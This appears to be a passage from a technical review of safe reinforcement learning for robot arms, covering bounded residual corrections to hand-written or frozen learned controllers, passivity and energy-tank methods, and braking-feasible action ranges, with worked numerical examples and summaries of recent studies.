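The TD3 results seriously undermine the idea that a correction preserves what the base controller can do. On the USB task, the base controller succeeded every time on its own, but never with a TD3 correction added. Schoettler and colleagues noticed that TD3's outputs drifted to the edge of the permitted range, whereas SAC's were less extreme. Whether the correction improved the working controller or made it fail therefore depended on the algorithm.

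### What the bound guarantees

How far a correction can take the arm depends on how strongly the base pulls back. Let $e$ be the tip's distance from the goal along one axis, and suppose that the arm carries out each commanded movement exactly. With the proportional base, the distance after the next step is

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + \alpha\,r_t, \qquad |r_t| \le 1$$

where $r_t$ is the residual policy's output. For a gain between 0 and 1, the base removes $k|e_t|$ at each step and the correction adds at most $\alpha$. The distance can grow only while $\alpha$ exceeds $k|e_t|$, so in the long run

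$$|e| \le \frac{\alpha}{k}$$

Suppose each command can move the tip by up to 5 cm per step, as in the robosuite example, and the correction is limited to a tenth of that, so $\alpha$ is 5 mm. With the gains from the connector study, the farthest the residual policy can hold the tip from the goal is 5 mm horizontally and 17 mm vertically. These limits still hold under imperfect tracking if the arm completes a fixed fraction of each commanded movement, because this reduces the controller's pull toward the goal and the correction by the same factor.

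Now replace the proportional controller with a recorded sequence of movements that the robot replays regardless of where it is. Nothing pulls the tip back towards the recorded path, so

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \alpha\,r_t, \qquad |e_n| \le n\,\alpha$$

where $e$ is now the distance from that path. With the same 5 mm limit, the tip can be 50 cm off course after 100 steps, which is ten seconds at 10 Hz. Random corrections partly cancel out and typically lead to a deviation of only about 3 cm, but a policy that has learned to prefer one direction can reach the full 50 cm. If the recording contains absolute positions instead of movements, the setpoint never strays more than 5 mm from it, because each command starts afresh from the recording. A harmless-looking $\alpha$ can therefore mean a deviation of 5 mm or half a metre, depending on the base and its action space.

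The same reasoning applies to forces. Suppose the base is the example arm's spring, with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and the correction is a force of up to 10 N at the tip. A constant 10 N correction then moves the tip 1 cm. With damping of 110 N per m/s, no sequence of corrections can move it further from rest. With a tenth of that damping, a correction that reverses in time with the arm's natural swing, about three times a second, could build up a deviation of 6.4 cm. So when the arm has momentum, $\alpha/k$ gives the steady deviation, and the base also needs enough damping to limit the peaks.

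These bounds limit how far the robot can deviate from what the base controller would do, so they are useful only if the base controller is safe. If the base controller places its setpoint 10 cm below the tabletop, the example arm presses with 100 N, and a 5 mm correction can reduce that force to 95 N or raise it to 105 N.

### Too small to help, too large to protect

Critics point out that a correction small enough to be safe may be too small to repair a bad base. The bound $\alpha/k$ is also the largest steady error that a correction can cancel. If the base aims 1 mm to one side of a socket with a gain of 1, the correction must reach at least 1 mm. If it aims 2 cm too high with a gain of 0.3, the correction must reach at least 6 mm. A stiffer base keeps the arm closer to its intended path but also makes its errors in aim harder to correct.

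A small $\alpha$ protects the surroundings much better than it protects the task, because even a small correction can cause failure. With a horizontal gain of 1, an output stuck at a 5 mm limit would hold a plug 5 mm from its socket permanently, and Schoettler and colleagues found that errors of 1 mm were enough to cause consistent failure. A saturated correction could thus make a controller that always succeeds fail every time, without taking the arm far from where it should be.

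A larger $\alpha$ can instead let the residual policy overpower the base controller, because real controllers have a largest command of their own. Suppose the base never moves the tip by more than 2 cm per step. With an $\alpha$ of 5 mm, the base can always overcome the correction. With an $\alpha$ of 3 cm, the policy can push the tip 1 cm further away at every step even when the base opposes it fully, so the base no longer confines the tip. With an $\alpha$ of 7 cm, the policy could cancel any base command and still impose any movement up to 5 cm, so it would have full authority even if the sum were clipped to 5 cm.

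A related objection is that a stability proof for the base does not carry over to the sum of the base and the learned correction. Johannink and colleagues state that a well-designed base can make the robot's error shrink exponentially "if the learned controller is neglected", but nobody has checked the learned controller. Suppose the base has a gain of 0.3 and the residual policy has learned to push away from the goal by half of the current distance. The distance is then multiplied by 1.2 at every step, and without a bound it grows for as long as the arm has room. With an $\alpha$ of 5 mm, the correction reaches its limit once the tip is 1 cm away. The growth then slows, and the tip settles 1.7 cm from the goal instead of returning to it as the proof for the base alone predicts.

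Engineers have tried to recover more of the proof. One group restricted the residual policy to a linear function of the state to preserve the controller's guarantees, but *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this greatly limits how much learning can improve the base controller. Another option is a shield that overrides any correction that would increase a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling in a stable system. If the shield intervenes often, it determines much of the robot's behavior, and the residual policy has far less freedom than its $\alpha$ suggests.

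### From hand-written controllers to frozen networks

More recent systems replace the hand-written base with a network trained on human demonstrations. They freeze this network so that further learning cannot damage its existing skills, and train a much smaller network to correct its output. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026, *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*) report that the correction's scale is typically small, such as 0.1, relative to the base's normalized actions. They took the exact scale for each task from Policy Decorator (2024), a method that combines bounded corrections with progressive exploration. Designers therefore tune $\alpha$ for performance on each task rather than deriving it from a force or distance that the surroundings can tolerate.

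Introducing the correction gradually delays its full effect without reducing it. If $\alpha$ rises from zero to 5 mm during training, the residual policy has little influence early on, when it performs worst, but by the end it can still move a replayed trajectory by 50 cm in 100 steps. Any guarantee for the trained system must therefore be based on the final value of $\alpha$.

A small $\alpha$ also slows learning. Ma and colleagues estimate that even Policy Decorator needs more than a million interactions, or 28 hours of continuous motion at 10 Hz. They attribute part of this slowness to the critic, which receives only the sum of the base command and the correction. When the base command is about ten times as large as the correction, the critic barely distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. Rescaling the signals inside the critic made it more sensitive to the difference.

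Ma and colleagues also recorded 20,000 steps of the base acting alone before training began, so that the critic could learn what the base normally achieves. Without this recording, the hardest task, a peg insertion, failed completely. With both changes, learning was about five times as fast as with earlier methods across six simulated tasks. The recording would also be practical on a real robot, because it uses only the trusted base and would take only 33 minutes at 10 Hz.

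### Does a frozen network pull back?

A frozen imitation policy observes the scene and can steer back towards the demonstrated path, but only where the demonstrations taught it to recover. Many such policies also observe the scene only once per action chunk. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses a residual policy that acts at every step to correct a vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs chunks of 16 actions.

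If the 16 actions are movements, the base behaves like a recording until the chunk ends, and a 5 mm correction can add up to a deviation of 8 cm. Suppose that each new chunk removes a share $\kappa$ of the deviation present at its start. With $H$ steps per chunk, the deviation at the end of a chunk is at most

$$\frac{H\,\alpha}{\kappa}$$

in the long run. If each chunk corrects half the deviation, that is 16 cm, more than thirty times the permitted correction. By then the arm may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and nobody knows what $\kappa$ is there. It could even be negative, because imitation policies are known for small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations and then to larger errors. If deviations grew by 5% per step without any help, corrections of 5 mm could take the arm about a metre off course in 50 steps, compared with 25 cm for a recording.

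A VLA therefore resembles a restoring base near its demonstrations, but further away it resembles a recording or something worse. Absolute poses help, because corrections then don't accumulate within a chunk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their residual policy can correct mild deviations but cannot recover from states far outside the VLA's training data.

### Correcting learned policies on real robots

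Kim and colleagues avoided exploration on the real robot. They replayed the same human demonstrations in simulation to train a simulated twin of their VLA, GR00T-N1.5, then trained the residual policy on top of the twin. The residual policy sees object positions, the arm's state and the VLA's proposed action, but no images, so differences in lighting and texture don't affect it. On a real Franka arm, with no further training, successes rose from 42 to 76 out of 100 trials, with 20 trials for each of five tasks. The smallest gain was in standing a cup upright, from 5 to 8 successes. Their formula has no separate scale factor for the correction, so the result supports correcting a VLA but doesn't identify a safe $\alpha$.

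Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let a Franka arm practise on its own. They froze another VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, and executed its action plus a scaled correction, with the sum clipped to the permitted range. A gate, which uses the critic, adds a further restriction. The robot carries out the corrected action only if

$$Q(s, u_{base} + \alpha\,u_{res}) - Q(s, u_{base}) > \delta$$

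where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward and $\delta$ a threshold. Otherwise it carries out the VLA's original action. Average success over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, measured over five training runs with 20 trials per task in each. Without the gate, the improvement was much smaller. The gate is only as good as the critic, though, and the critic is itself a learned network that estimates task success, not force.

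In one representative run of six hours and 456 episodes, people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, 21 of them because an object had landed in an awkward position. Fang and colleagues don't state the value of $\alpha$, so readers can't calculate from the paper how far the correction could have moved the arm.

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. It describes a system for a UR5e arm that learns corrections to $\pi_{0.5}$ and Diffusion Policy, a smaller imitation policy, on three tasks with an industrial plug. The frozen policies alone succeeded 50% to 80% of the time, and the corrected ones more than 90% after 40 to 90 minutes of training, though the paper gives no trial counts. The system multiplies the correction by a factor between 0 and 1 to keep it from overriding the base policy, but the paper doesn't give the factor's value, and the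 published algorithm leaves the factor out.

Reaching a joint limit or meeting excessive external force could trigger an automatic emergency stop. In an hour of learning to insert the plug, the robot triggered 15 stops when it explored alone and 2 when a person watched and intervened, so adding a scaled correction to a working base policy did not by itself prevent frequent stops. Each count comes from a single hour of training, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the frozen policy alone or an unrestricted policy would have stopped. The comparison therefore shows that supervision helped, but not how much protection the scale factor provided. The success rate on the insertion task was 93% when the residual policy received force measurements and 50% when it did not.

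In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) penalize large corrections during training instead of imposing a hard bound. They freeze a small imitation policy trained on 20 demonstrations and train a residual policy to correct it. The penalty is weak, at 0.005 for a correction of one unit, compared with a reward of 10 for a successful episode. A person takes over when the motion looks likely to cause failure or damage, and the residual policy learns to imitate those interventions. On five tasks with a UR5 arm, success rates rose from 28–70% to 88–100%, averaged over three training runs with 50 starting positions each.

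Their comparisons show how easily a learned correction can make a robot perform worse than its base policy alone. A simpler version of their method kept the human interventions but did not start the correction at zero, imitate the interventions or penalize the actions that led to them. It ended at between 0% and 24%, below the frozen policy on every task. ResFiT, an earlier method that learns corrections on real robots without human guidance, reached at most 4%, although an imitation policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, 100, scored at least 60% on every task without any correction. Each method had only 20 or 45 minutes to learn, depending on the task, which may be too little for one that explores without human guidance. Still, a factory robot would have performed better during that time with no correction.

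These systems provide good evidence for correcting a frozen policy instead of retraining it, especially when a person guides the learning. They provide much less evidence about $\alpha$. To choose a bound, an engineer would need a comparison of several bounds on the real robot with forces recorded, and none of the four provides one.

### Weighing the controller against the policy

An additive correction has the same limit everywhere, whether the policy has visited a situation a thousand times or never. Rana and colleagues object to this and propose to let confidence decide. In Bayesian Controller Fusion, the hand-written controller and the learned policy each propose a range of actions, and the less uncertain of the two dominates. If both proposals are bell-shaped distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$, the standard Bayesian way to combine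 them gives the mean

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_p^2\,\mu_c + \sigma_c^2\,\mu_p}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

Suppose the controller proposes no sideways movement, with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and the policy proposes 50 mm. If the policy's standard deviation is also 50 mm, the combined command is only 0.5 mm. If practice has reduced it to 2 mm, the command is 43 mm. Compared with a 5 mm bound, this gives the policy less influence while it is inexperienced and far more once it has practiced. It also avoids the tradeoff in choosing $\alpha$, where a value small enough to protect may be too small for the policy to help.

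The protection now depends on how well the policy estimates its own uncertainty. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong action in an unfamiliar situation, the 43 mm command goes through, whereas a residual policy could change the command by no more than its 5 mm limit. Rana and colleagues also assume, as residual learning does, that the hand-written controller is cautious and keeps the robot safe. Their two real-robot tasks, navigation and reaching, involve motion through free space, so they don't test how the method behaves when the controller and the policy give conflicting commands while the arm is pressing on something.

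## The case for provable limits on energy and motion

A setpoint clip or a bounded correction restricts one command at a time. Supporters of provable limits argue that a policy can stay within such bounds at every step and still bring the arm into a dangerous state over several steps, because the outcome depends on the closed loop of policy, controller, arm and surroundings. They want to limit a quantity that describes the whole loop, such as its energy or the arm's stopping distance, and to prove that no sequence of commands can push that quantity past the limit.

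A policy that chooses its own stiffness, as in VICES, illustrates the problem. Suppose the permitted range is 200 to 1,000 N/m. Someone pushes the tip of the example arm 5 cm away from a fixed setpoint at 200 N/m and lets go just as the policy raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m. The policy returns to 200 N/m as the tip passes back through the setpoint. Without damping, the tip swings out 11 cm on the far side. If the policy repeats the sequence there, the next swing reaches 25 cm. Each swing multiplies the energy by five, although the setpoint never moves and the stiffness never leaves its range. Strong damping would stop the growth, but the amount needed depends on how the policy changes the stiffness.

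### Passivity and the energy of a variable spring

The property to prove is passivity: a passive system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. To test for it, engineers choose a storage function $V$, a formula for the energy in the arm and its controller. If the surroundings push on the tip with a force $F_{ext}$ while it moves at velocity $\dot x$, they supply the power $F_{ext}\,\dot x$, and passivity requires

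$$\dot V \le F_{ext}\,\dot x$$

Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, explain why passivity matters for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. Two passive systems remain passive when they touch, so a passive robot in contact with a passive object, such as a table or a loose tool, cannot build up energy without bound, whatever the object's mass or stiffness. For any robot that is not passive, there is some passive object that would destabilise it. Passivity is attractive for learning because nobody has to model what an exploring robot will touch. People are not passive, because their muscles supply energy, but contact with them remains stable if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as they add.

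For the example arm, write $m$ for the mass at the tip and $e = x_d - x$ for its offset from the setpoint. The stored energy is the motion of the mass plus the stretch of the spring:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}K e^2$$

The controller and the surroundings together accelerate the mass, so $m\ddot x = K e - D\dot x + F_{ext}$. With a fixed setpoint, $\dot e = -\dot x$. Differentiating $V$ and inserting both relations gives

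$$\dot V = \dot x\,(K e - D\dot x + F_{ext}) - K e\,\dot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot K e^2 = F_{ext}\,\dot x - D\dot x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot K e^2$$

The first term is the power from outside, and the second is what the damping removes. The third appears only when the stiffness changes. A constant spring is therefore passive, and a softening one is too, but a stiffening one adds energy at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2\dot K$. The arm satisfies the inequality above as long as

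$$\tfrac{1}{2}\dot K e^2 \le D\dot x^2$$

At a 5 cm offset, raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m adds ½ × 0.05² × 800 = 1 J to the spring, taking it from 0.25 J to 1.25 J without the tip moving. The added energy is enough to move 3 kg at about 0.8 m/s. If the controller also applies its usual damping of 110 N per m/s, much of the energy turns into heat as the tip returns, and the tip peaks at about 0.34 m/s.

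### Checking the stiffness in advance

The inequality just derived depends on the arm's offset and velocity, which nobody knows before the robot moves. Kronander and Billard looked in 2016 for a condition without them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee*, restate it, and for a single axis it reads

$$\dot K + \alpha\dot D - 2\alpha K \le 0, \qquad \alpha \le \frac{D_{min}}{m}$$

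where $D_{min}$ is the lowest damping that occurs and $\alpha$ is now a constant with the unit of a rate. An engineer can check a planned stiffness profile against it at a desk. Nobody can plan the profile of a policy that is still learning, but a controller could use the same inequality as a rate limit on stiffness. Suppose the example arm always adjusts its damping so that it just avoids overshooting. Going from 200 to 1,000 N/m then takes at least 117 ms, slightly longer than one step of a 10 Hz policy.

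Zhang, Cheng and colleagues derive a looser condition from a different storage function, without the term for changing damping, and it would allow the same rise in 61 ms. Both conditions let a stationary arm stiffen, which the energy calculation above forbids. The explanation lies in what the proofs count as supplied energy. They compare the growth of storage with the integral of

$$(\dot e + \alpha e)\,F_{ext}$$

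where $e$ here has the opposite sign, the tip's position minus the setpoint. If someone holds the example arm still at 5 cm and 200 N/m, the hand exerts 10 N and does no work, yet this expression credits it with about 8 W. The proofs do establish that the arm returns to its setpoint when nobody pushes. They do not show that it gives out no more physical energy than it received.

### Building an energy tank

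Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi proposed a more flexible method in 2013, in *A tank-based approach to impedance control with variable stiffness*. Damping continuously removes energy from a moving arm. Their controller records how much is removed and lets later increases in stiffness add up to that amount.

The tank begins as a single number, $E_T$, the balance in joules. Damping pays in at the rate $D\dot x^2$, and a rise in stiffness draws out exactly what it adds to the spring:

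$$\dot E_T = D\dot x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\dot K e^2$$

Adding this to the earlier expression for $\dot V$ cancels both terms and leaves

$$\dot V + \dot E_T = F_{ext}\,\dot x$$

The arm and tank together are therefore passive however the policy changes the stiffness, provided that the tank's energy balance never becomes negative. A lower bound slightly above zero ensures this. When the balance reaches that bound, a software valve blocks further increases in stiffness but still allows reductions, because they release energy.

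Suppose the example arm is at rest 5 cm from its setpoint with a stiffness of 200 N/m, and the tank holds 0.5 J above its lower bound. The policy commands 1,000 N/m, which would require 1 J. The tank can supply enough energy for a rise of 2 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 400 N/m, so the valve stops the increase at 600 N/m. At an offset of 1 cm, the full rise would require only 0.04 J and the valve would stay open. At 10 cm, the same 0.5 J would allow a rise of just 100 N/m. The tank thus restricts the policy most when the offset is large, which is when extra stiffness is most dangerous.

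A tank also needs an upper bound. If a person guides the example arm at 0.25 m/s against its damping, the damping adds energy to the tank at 6.9 W. After ten seconds, an unbounded tank would hold 69 J from this alone, enough to accelerate 3 kg to 6.8 m/s. With an upper bound of 1 J, the surplus is lost as heat. Zanella and colleagues point out that an overfilled tank still satisfies the definition of passivity but never intervenes, so a proof of passivity is weak evidence of safety unless the energy budget is close to what the task needs.

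The tank can release even a small amount of energy too quickly. Releasing 0.5 J within a one-millisecond tick amounts to 500 W. Later designs therefore also limit power, $\tfrac{1}{2}\dot K e^2 \le P_{max}$. With $P_{max}$ at 2 W and an offset $e$ of 5 cm, the stiffness $K$ can rise by at most 1,600 N/m per second, so the permitted increase of 400 N/m takes at least a quarter of a second.

### Tanks under learned policies

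Zanella and colleagues connected a tank to reinforcement learning, and theirs pays for all the work of the motors, not only for changes in stiffness. If $w_k$ is the vector of joint torques during time step $k$ and $q_k$ the joint positions at its start, the tank loses

$$\Delta E = \max\!\left(0,\; w_k^\top (q_{k+1} - q_k)\right)$$

in that step. The product is the exact work, with no approximation, if the torque stays constant during the step and the position sensor sits at the motor. The tank never refills. When it is empty, the controller sets the torques to zero.

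Such a tank limits the energy available for one task, so someone has to choose its size. Zanella and colleagues run a finished policy without a tank for 100 episodes and set the budget slightly above the highest consumption they record. An empty tank then also indicates that something is abnormal, because a normal run would not have used so much energy. They tested this in simulation on another team's door-opening policy. When they disturbed the arm with an external force field, the policy kept using energy without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. Neither the policy nor its training had to change.

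They also trained a policy with the tank in place, on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright. The episode ended if the tank emptied. Across five training runs, the constrained policies took longer to learn but eventually reached the same reward as unconstrained ones and used less energy. At times during training, the unconstrained policies used almost 50 times as much. The team had to keep all rewards at or above zero, because a policy that collects penalties at every step can improve its score by emptying the tank to end the episode early.

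These results come from simulation, and one of the two tasks has a single joint. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) used a real Franka arm, which had to move a tool through a maze by touch alone. Each action moved the setpoint by up to 3 cm along two axes and set two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m. They trained the policies in simulation, some with only a 40 N force limit and others with additional limits on total energy or power. Violating any limit ended the episode.

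During this training they left out the filter that enforces the energy limits, because a filter that silently corrects a bad action also hides its consequences, and the policy would never learn to use energy sparingly. They added the filter afterwards, with an energy budget of 6 J and a power limit of 0.5 W.

In simulated tests of 100 episodes for each of three training runs, policies trained with only the force limit succeeded every time. The success rate was 99.3% with an 8 J energy budget and 91.3% with a 4 J budget. Adding a 0.7 W power limit to the 8 J budget lowered the success rate to 62%, with large differences between runs. Each policy was tested under the limits it was trained with, so the rates also reflect how strict those limits were. When all policies were tested under the same 6 J and 0.5 W limits, the policy trained without energy limits consistently broke the power limit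 if the filter was off. With the filter on, no policy broke the energy or power limit, but one exceeded the 40 N force limit twice, which the filter was not designed to prevent.

On the real arm, the three policies trained with energy limits completed all nine of their trials. The policy trained without them failed one of its three trials because it pressed too hard at a turn. One failure is too little evidence to show that training with energy limits made the difference.

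Zhang and colleagues' tank also has a gap, which the earlier derivation helps to locate. Energy leaves the tank when the spring does work on the moving arm, so stiffening a stationary arm draws nothing from it at that moment. If the example arm is stationary at 5 cm with 0.5 J in the tank, the policy can raise the stiffness straight to 1,000 N/m, where the spring holds 1.25 J. Once the arm moves and the tank runs out, the valve only prevents further stiffening, and the spring still releases the rest of its energy. The power limit slows this release by scaling down the controller's torques. It is therefore essential here, which fits Zhang and colleagues' own argument that a bound on total energy is not enough.

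Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, let the tank scale the policy's command directly. At each 10 ms step, the controller computes the power $p$ as the absolute value of commanded force times velocity, and multiplies the command by

$$\gamma = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{P_{max}}{p},\; \frac{E_T}{p\,\Delta t}\right)$$

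where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The second entry enforces the power limit, and the third prevents the command from spending more than the tank holds. Because $p$ is an absolute value, braking drains this tank as much as pushing does, and nothing refills it.

The policy in this system adjusts the weights of a probabilistic movement primitive (ProMP), a smooth trajectory built from overlapping bell-shaped curves, instead of choosing each small movement. In a real maze about a metre long, it succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for a policy that commanded velocities step by step. Its near-peak contact force, the level that the arm exceeded only 5% of the time, was 8.5 N, compared with 11.2 N for the stepwise policy. Both policies had the same tank, so these differences show the value of smooth trajectories, not of the tank. A simulated box-pushing task provides better evidence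 about the tank, because Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of policy with and without it. Smooth trajectories with the tank produced the lowest near-peak power, while stepwise commands without it gave the least stable training.

Measured power in the real maze still exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time with smooth trajectories and 3.1% with stepwise commands. The formula scales the controller's commanded force, but the measured power also includes the effects of contact. When the tip strikes a wall, it delivers its kinetic energy before the controller can reduce the force at the next 10 ms step.

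### Passivity without a tank

Some engineers object to letting a controller save dissipated energy as a budget for later motion. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that guide a person's hand movements with virtual springs. Its method lets a spring stiffen using only the power that damping is removing at that moment, so energy dissipated during earlier, harmless motion cannot drive a violent motion later.

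Their first method limits the deflection of the spring. A factor $d$ between 0 and 1 acts like a lever between spring and arm, so that the spring stretches by only $d\,e$, stores $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2Ke^2$ and pushes with $d^2Ke$. After every tick, the controller chooses the largest $d$ that the available energy permits:

$$d_{new} = \min\!\left(1,\; \sqrt{\frac{P_D\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 K_{old}\,e^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}K_{new}\,e^2}}\right)$$

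$P_D$ is the damping power. If the example arm is stationary at 5 cm, $P_D$ is zero, and a jump from 200 to 1,000 N/m gives $d = \sqrt{0.25/1.25} \approx 0.45$. The force is then 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 10 N, the same as before the jump. The new stiffness takes effect gradually as the arm starts to move.

The second method slows the change in stiffness until damping can dissipate the energy it adds, without limiting the deflection. The choice of method matters when the stiffness changes along only one axis. In a demonstration on a real arm, the stiffness varied along one axis while a 30 N load pulled along another. Limiting the deflection also weakened the spring along the loaded axis, so the arm sagged further, whereas the second method did not affect that axis.

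Mühlbauer and colleagues compared their methods with a reimplementation of the 2013 tank with a capacity of 1 J. When they switched on a spring whose setpoint was some distance away, the tank supplied the energy for the full stiffness at once, and the arm moved off quickly. When a person later pulled on the spring until the tank was empty, the controller chattered, switching the spring on and off at high frequency. They also totaled the energy by which each controller violated passivity, at start-up and in a test where the arm ran into a hard surface. The comparison included time-domain passivity control, an older technique that dissipates excess energy at every time step.

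| Controller | Violation at start-up | Violation in the impact test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy tank | 0.036 J | 1.17 J |
| Time-domain passivity control | 0.033 J | 1.01 J |
| New methods | 0.002 J | about 0.015 J |
| No protection | not reported | 1.75 J |

On this measure, the tank prevented only a third of the violations in the impact test. But the measure counts a violation whenever the energy of the arm and spring grows faster than the surroundings supply it, even if the extra energy was stored in the tank earlier. A tank is designed to release stored energy, which is consistent with its proof, so part of the 1.17 J may be allowed under the tank's own rule. The fast start and the chattering are harder to justify, because they are visible in the arm's motion however a violation is defined.

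The stricter rule has a drawback for a robot that learns alone. A stationary arm dissipates no power through damping, so a spring that starts at zero stiffness stays there until somebody pushes the arm. This suits a robot guided by hand. For autonomous motion, Mühlbauer and colleagues provide a starting energy allowance, which in one test was 0.2 J released at 0.3 W. At a 5 cm offset, that would raise the example arm's stiffness to 160 N/m after two thirds of a second, producing a pull of 8 N.

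Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, found another source of energy to pay for stiffness. Their controller can change the arm's apparent inertia, the mass that someone pushing on it would feel. If $M$ is this apparent mass and $\tilde x$ the distance from the setpoint, the condition becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\dot M\,\dot{\tilde x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot K\,\tilde x^2 \le D\,\dot{\tilde x}^2$$

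Reducing $M$ makes the first term negative, which allows a larger second term. An optimiser searches a thousand times per second for the rates of change closest to what the user wants that still satisfy the inequality. On the example arm at 0.3 m/s, cutting the apparent mass from 3 kg to 0.3 kg frees 0.12 J, enough to raise the stiffness by about 97 N/m at a 5 cm offset. The same reduction frees no energy if the arm is stationary relative to its setpoint.

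In experiments on a Kinova arm, the desired stiffness jumped repeatedly between 400 and 600 N/m. The 2013 tank emptied after about 15 seconds and could no longer follow the profile, while the optimiser tracked all of it. Dinc and colleagues tested Kronander and Billard's stability condition on the same profile only in simulation, where it failed for inertias above 1.5 kg.

However, the arm's real mass does not change. At an apparent mass of 0.3 kg and a speed of 1 m/s, the storage function includes 0.15 J of kinetic energy, but a tip with a real mass of 3 kg carries 1.5 J. The controller can make the tip feel lighter only by measuring the external force and reacting to it, and a hard impact may be over before it reacts. The proof therefore assumes that the external force is known and that the model of the arm's dynamics is accurate.

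### Room to brake

Energy limits do not keep an arm out of a forbidden region, so supporters of provable limits also want guarantees on motion. The usual workspace box clips the setpoint at the wall. An arm that arrives there with speed $v$ and can decelerate at no more than $b$ needs a further distance of

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 1 m/s and 5 m/s² that is 10 cm, on the wrong side of the wall. The example arm's damping could stop it within about 2 cm, but only with a force of 110 N and a deceleration of 37 m/s², far above the assumed limit. A policy that decides every 100 ms can also lose another 10 cm before it reacts.

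Designers can avoid the overrun by recalculating the permitted actions at every step, so that the arm always keeps enough room to brake. These are called kinematically feasible action ranges. Let $s$ now be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $T$ the length of a step. An acceleration $a$ is acceptable if the arm can still stop in time after carrying it out:

$$\frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} \le s - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$$

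as long as the arm is still moving towards the wall at the end of the step. Solving for $a$ gives the largest acceptable value. The table shows the result for a speed of 0.5 m/s, a step of 100 ms and a braking limit of 5 m/s². Negative values mean braking.

| Distance to the wall | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | −5 to 1.5 m/s² |
| 7.5 cm | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 5 cm | −5 to −1.9 m/s² |
| 2.5 cm | −5 m/s² only |

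The policy still outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the controller maps that interval onto the permitted range. At 5 cm, an output of 1 means braking at 1.9 m/s², and an output of −1 means braking at full strength. Every output is therefore valid without clipping. The proof is by induction: if the arm can stop in time now, the range contains at least the braking needed to do so, and after any action in the range the arm can still stop in time. Speed limits work the same way. A limit on jerk makes the arm begin braking earlier, because it cannot reach full deceleration at once. From the first day of training, such ranges would rule out the constraint-breaking joint-position commands that Aljalbout and colleagues recorded.

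ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold) extends the idea to constraints that involve several joints or curved surfaces. The designer writes each constraint as an equation, and the configurations that satisfy it form a surface. At any point on it, the tangent space contains the directions in which the arm can move without leaving the surface. The policy chooses a movement within the tangent space, and ATACOM converts it into joint velocities. For example, if a tool must stay on a whiteboard, the policy can slide it in two directions but has no action that lifts it off the board or drives it in.

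A table is different, since the tip may be above it but not below. ATACOM turns such an inequality into an equation with an additional variable, called a slack variable. For a height $z$ that must not be negative, a simple choice is

$$z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$$

No value of $\mu$ makes $z$ negative. Moving along this curve at a rate $u$ chosen by the policy changes the height at

$$\dot z = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\,u$$

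With heights in metres, if the policy commands a steady downward rate of 1 m/s, the tip descends at 0.41 m/s when it is 10 cm above the table, 0.14 m/s at 1 cm and 0.045 m/s at 1 mm. The tip slows even though the policy's output stays the same, and the arm never has to brake harder than 1 m/s².

Because the controller moves in small straight steps, it gradually drifts off a curved surface. A single 5 cm step along the tangent of a sphere with a radius of 50 cm ends 2.5 mm outside it. ATACOM therefore adds a correction to the policy's choice:

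$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot q\\ \dot\mu\end{pmatrix} = N u - \lambda\,J_c^{+}\,c$$

The columns of $N$ are the tangent directions, and $c$ is the current constraint violation. The matrix $J_c^{+}$ converts $c$ into the shortest movement that removes the violation, at a speed set by the gain $\lambda$.

Both methods' guarantees apply to the commanded trajectory, which a compliant arm does not follow exactly. The example arm needs 15 N to decelerate 3 kg at 5 m/s². If the spring has to supply this force, the tip runs 1.5 cm ahead of its setpoint, or 7.5 cm at a stiffness of 200 N/m. The softness that makes contact gentle therefore uses up part of the safety distance, so designers must either place the wall further out or calculate the braking force in advance and add it to the command.

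### Large forces from a passive arm

Critics' main objection is that passivity limits energy, but people and workpieces are often harmed by force. With constant stiffness, the example arm is passive even when its setpoint is 20 cm inside a table and it presses down with 200 N, all of which would act on a hand caught between the gripper and the table.

Energy tanks do not prevent force from building up at a blocked tip, because a blocked tip does no work. Zanella, Zhang and Huang and their colleagues calculate power as force times velocity, so it is zero at standstill whatever the force. A power limit of 2 W still allows 200 N at 1 cm/s. In an impact test by Mühlbauer and colleagues, the setpoint kept moving for half a second after a hard surface had stopped the arm. This further stretched the spring between the setpoint and the arm, but they counted the added energy as legitimate input because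 it came from a moving setpoint.

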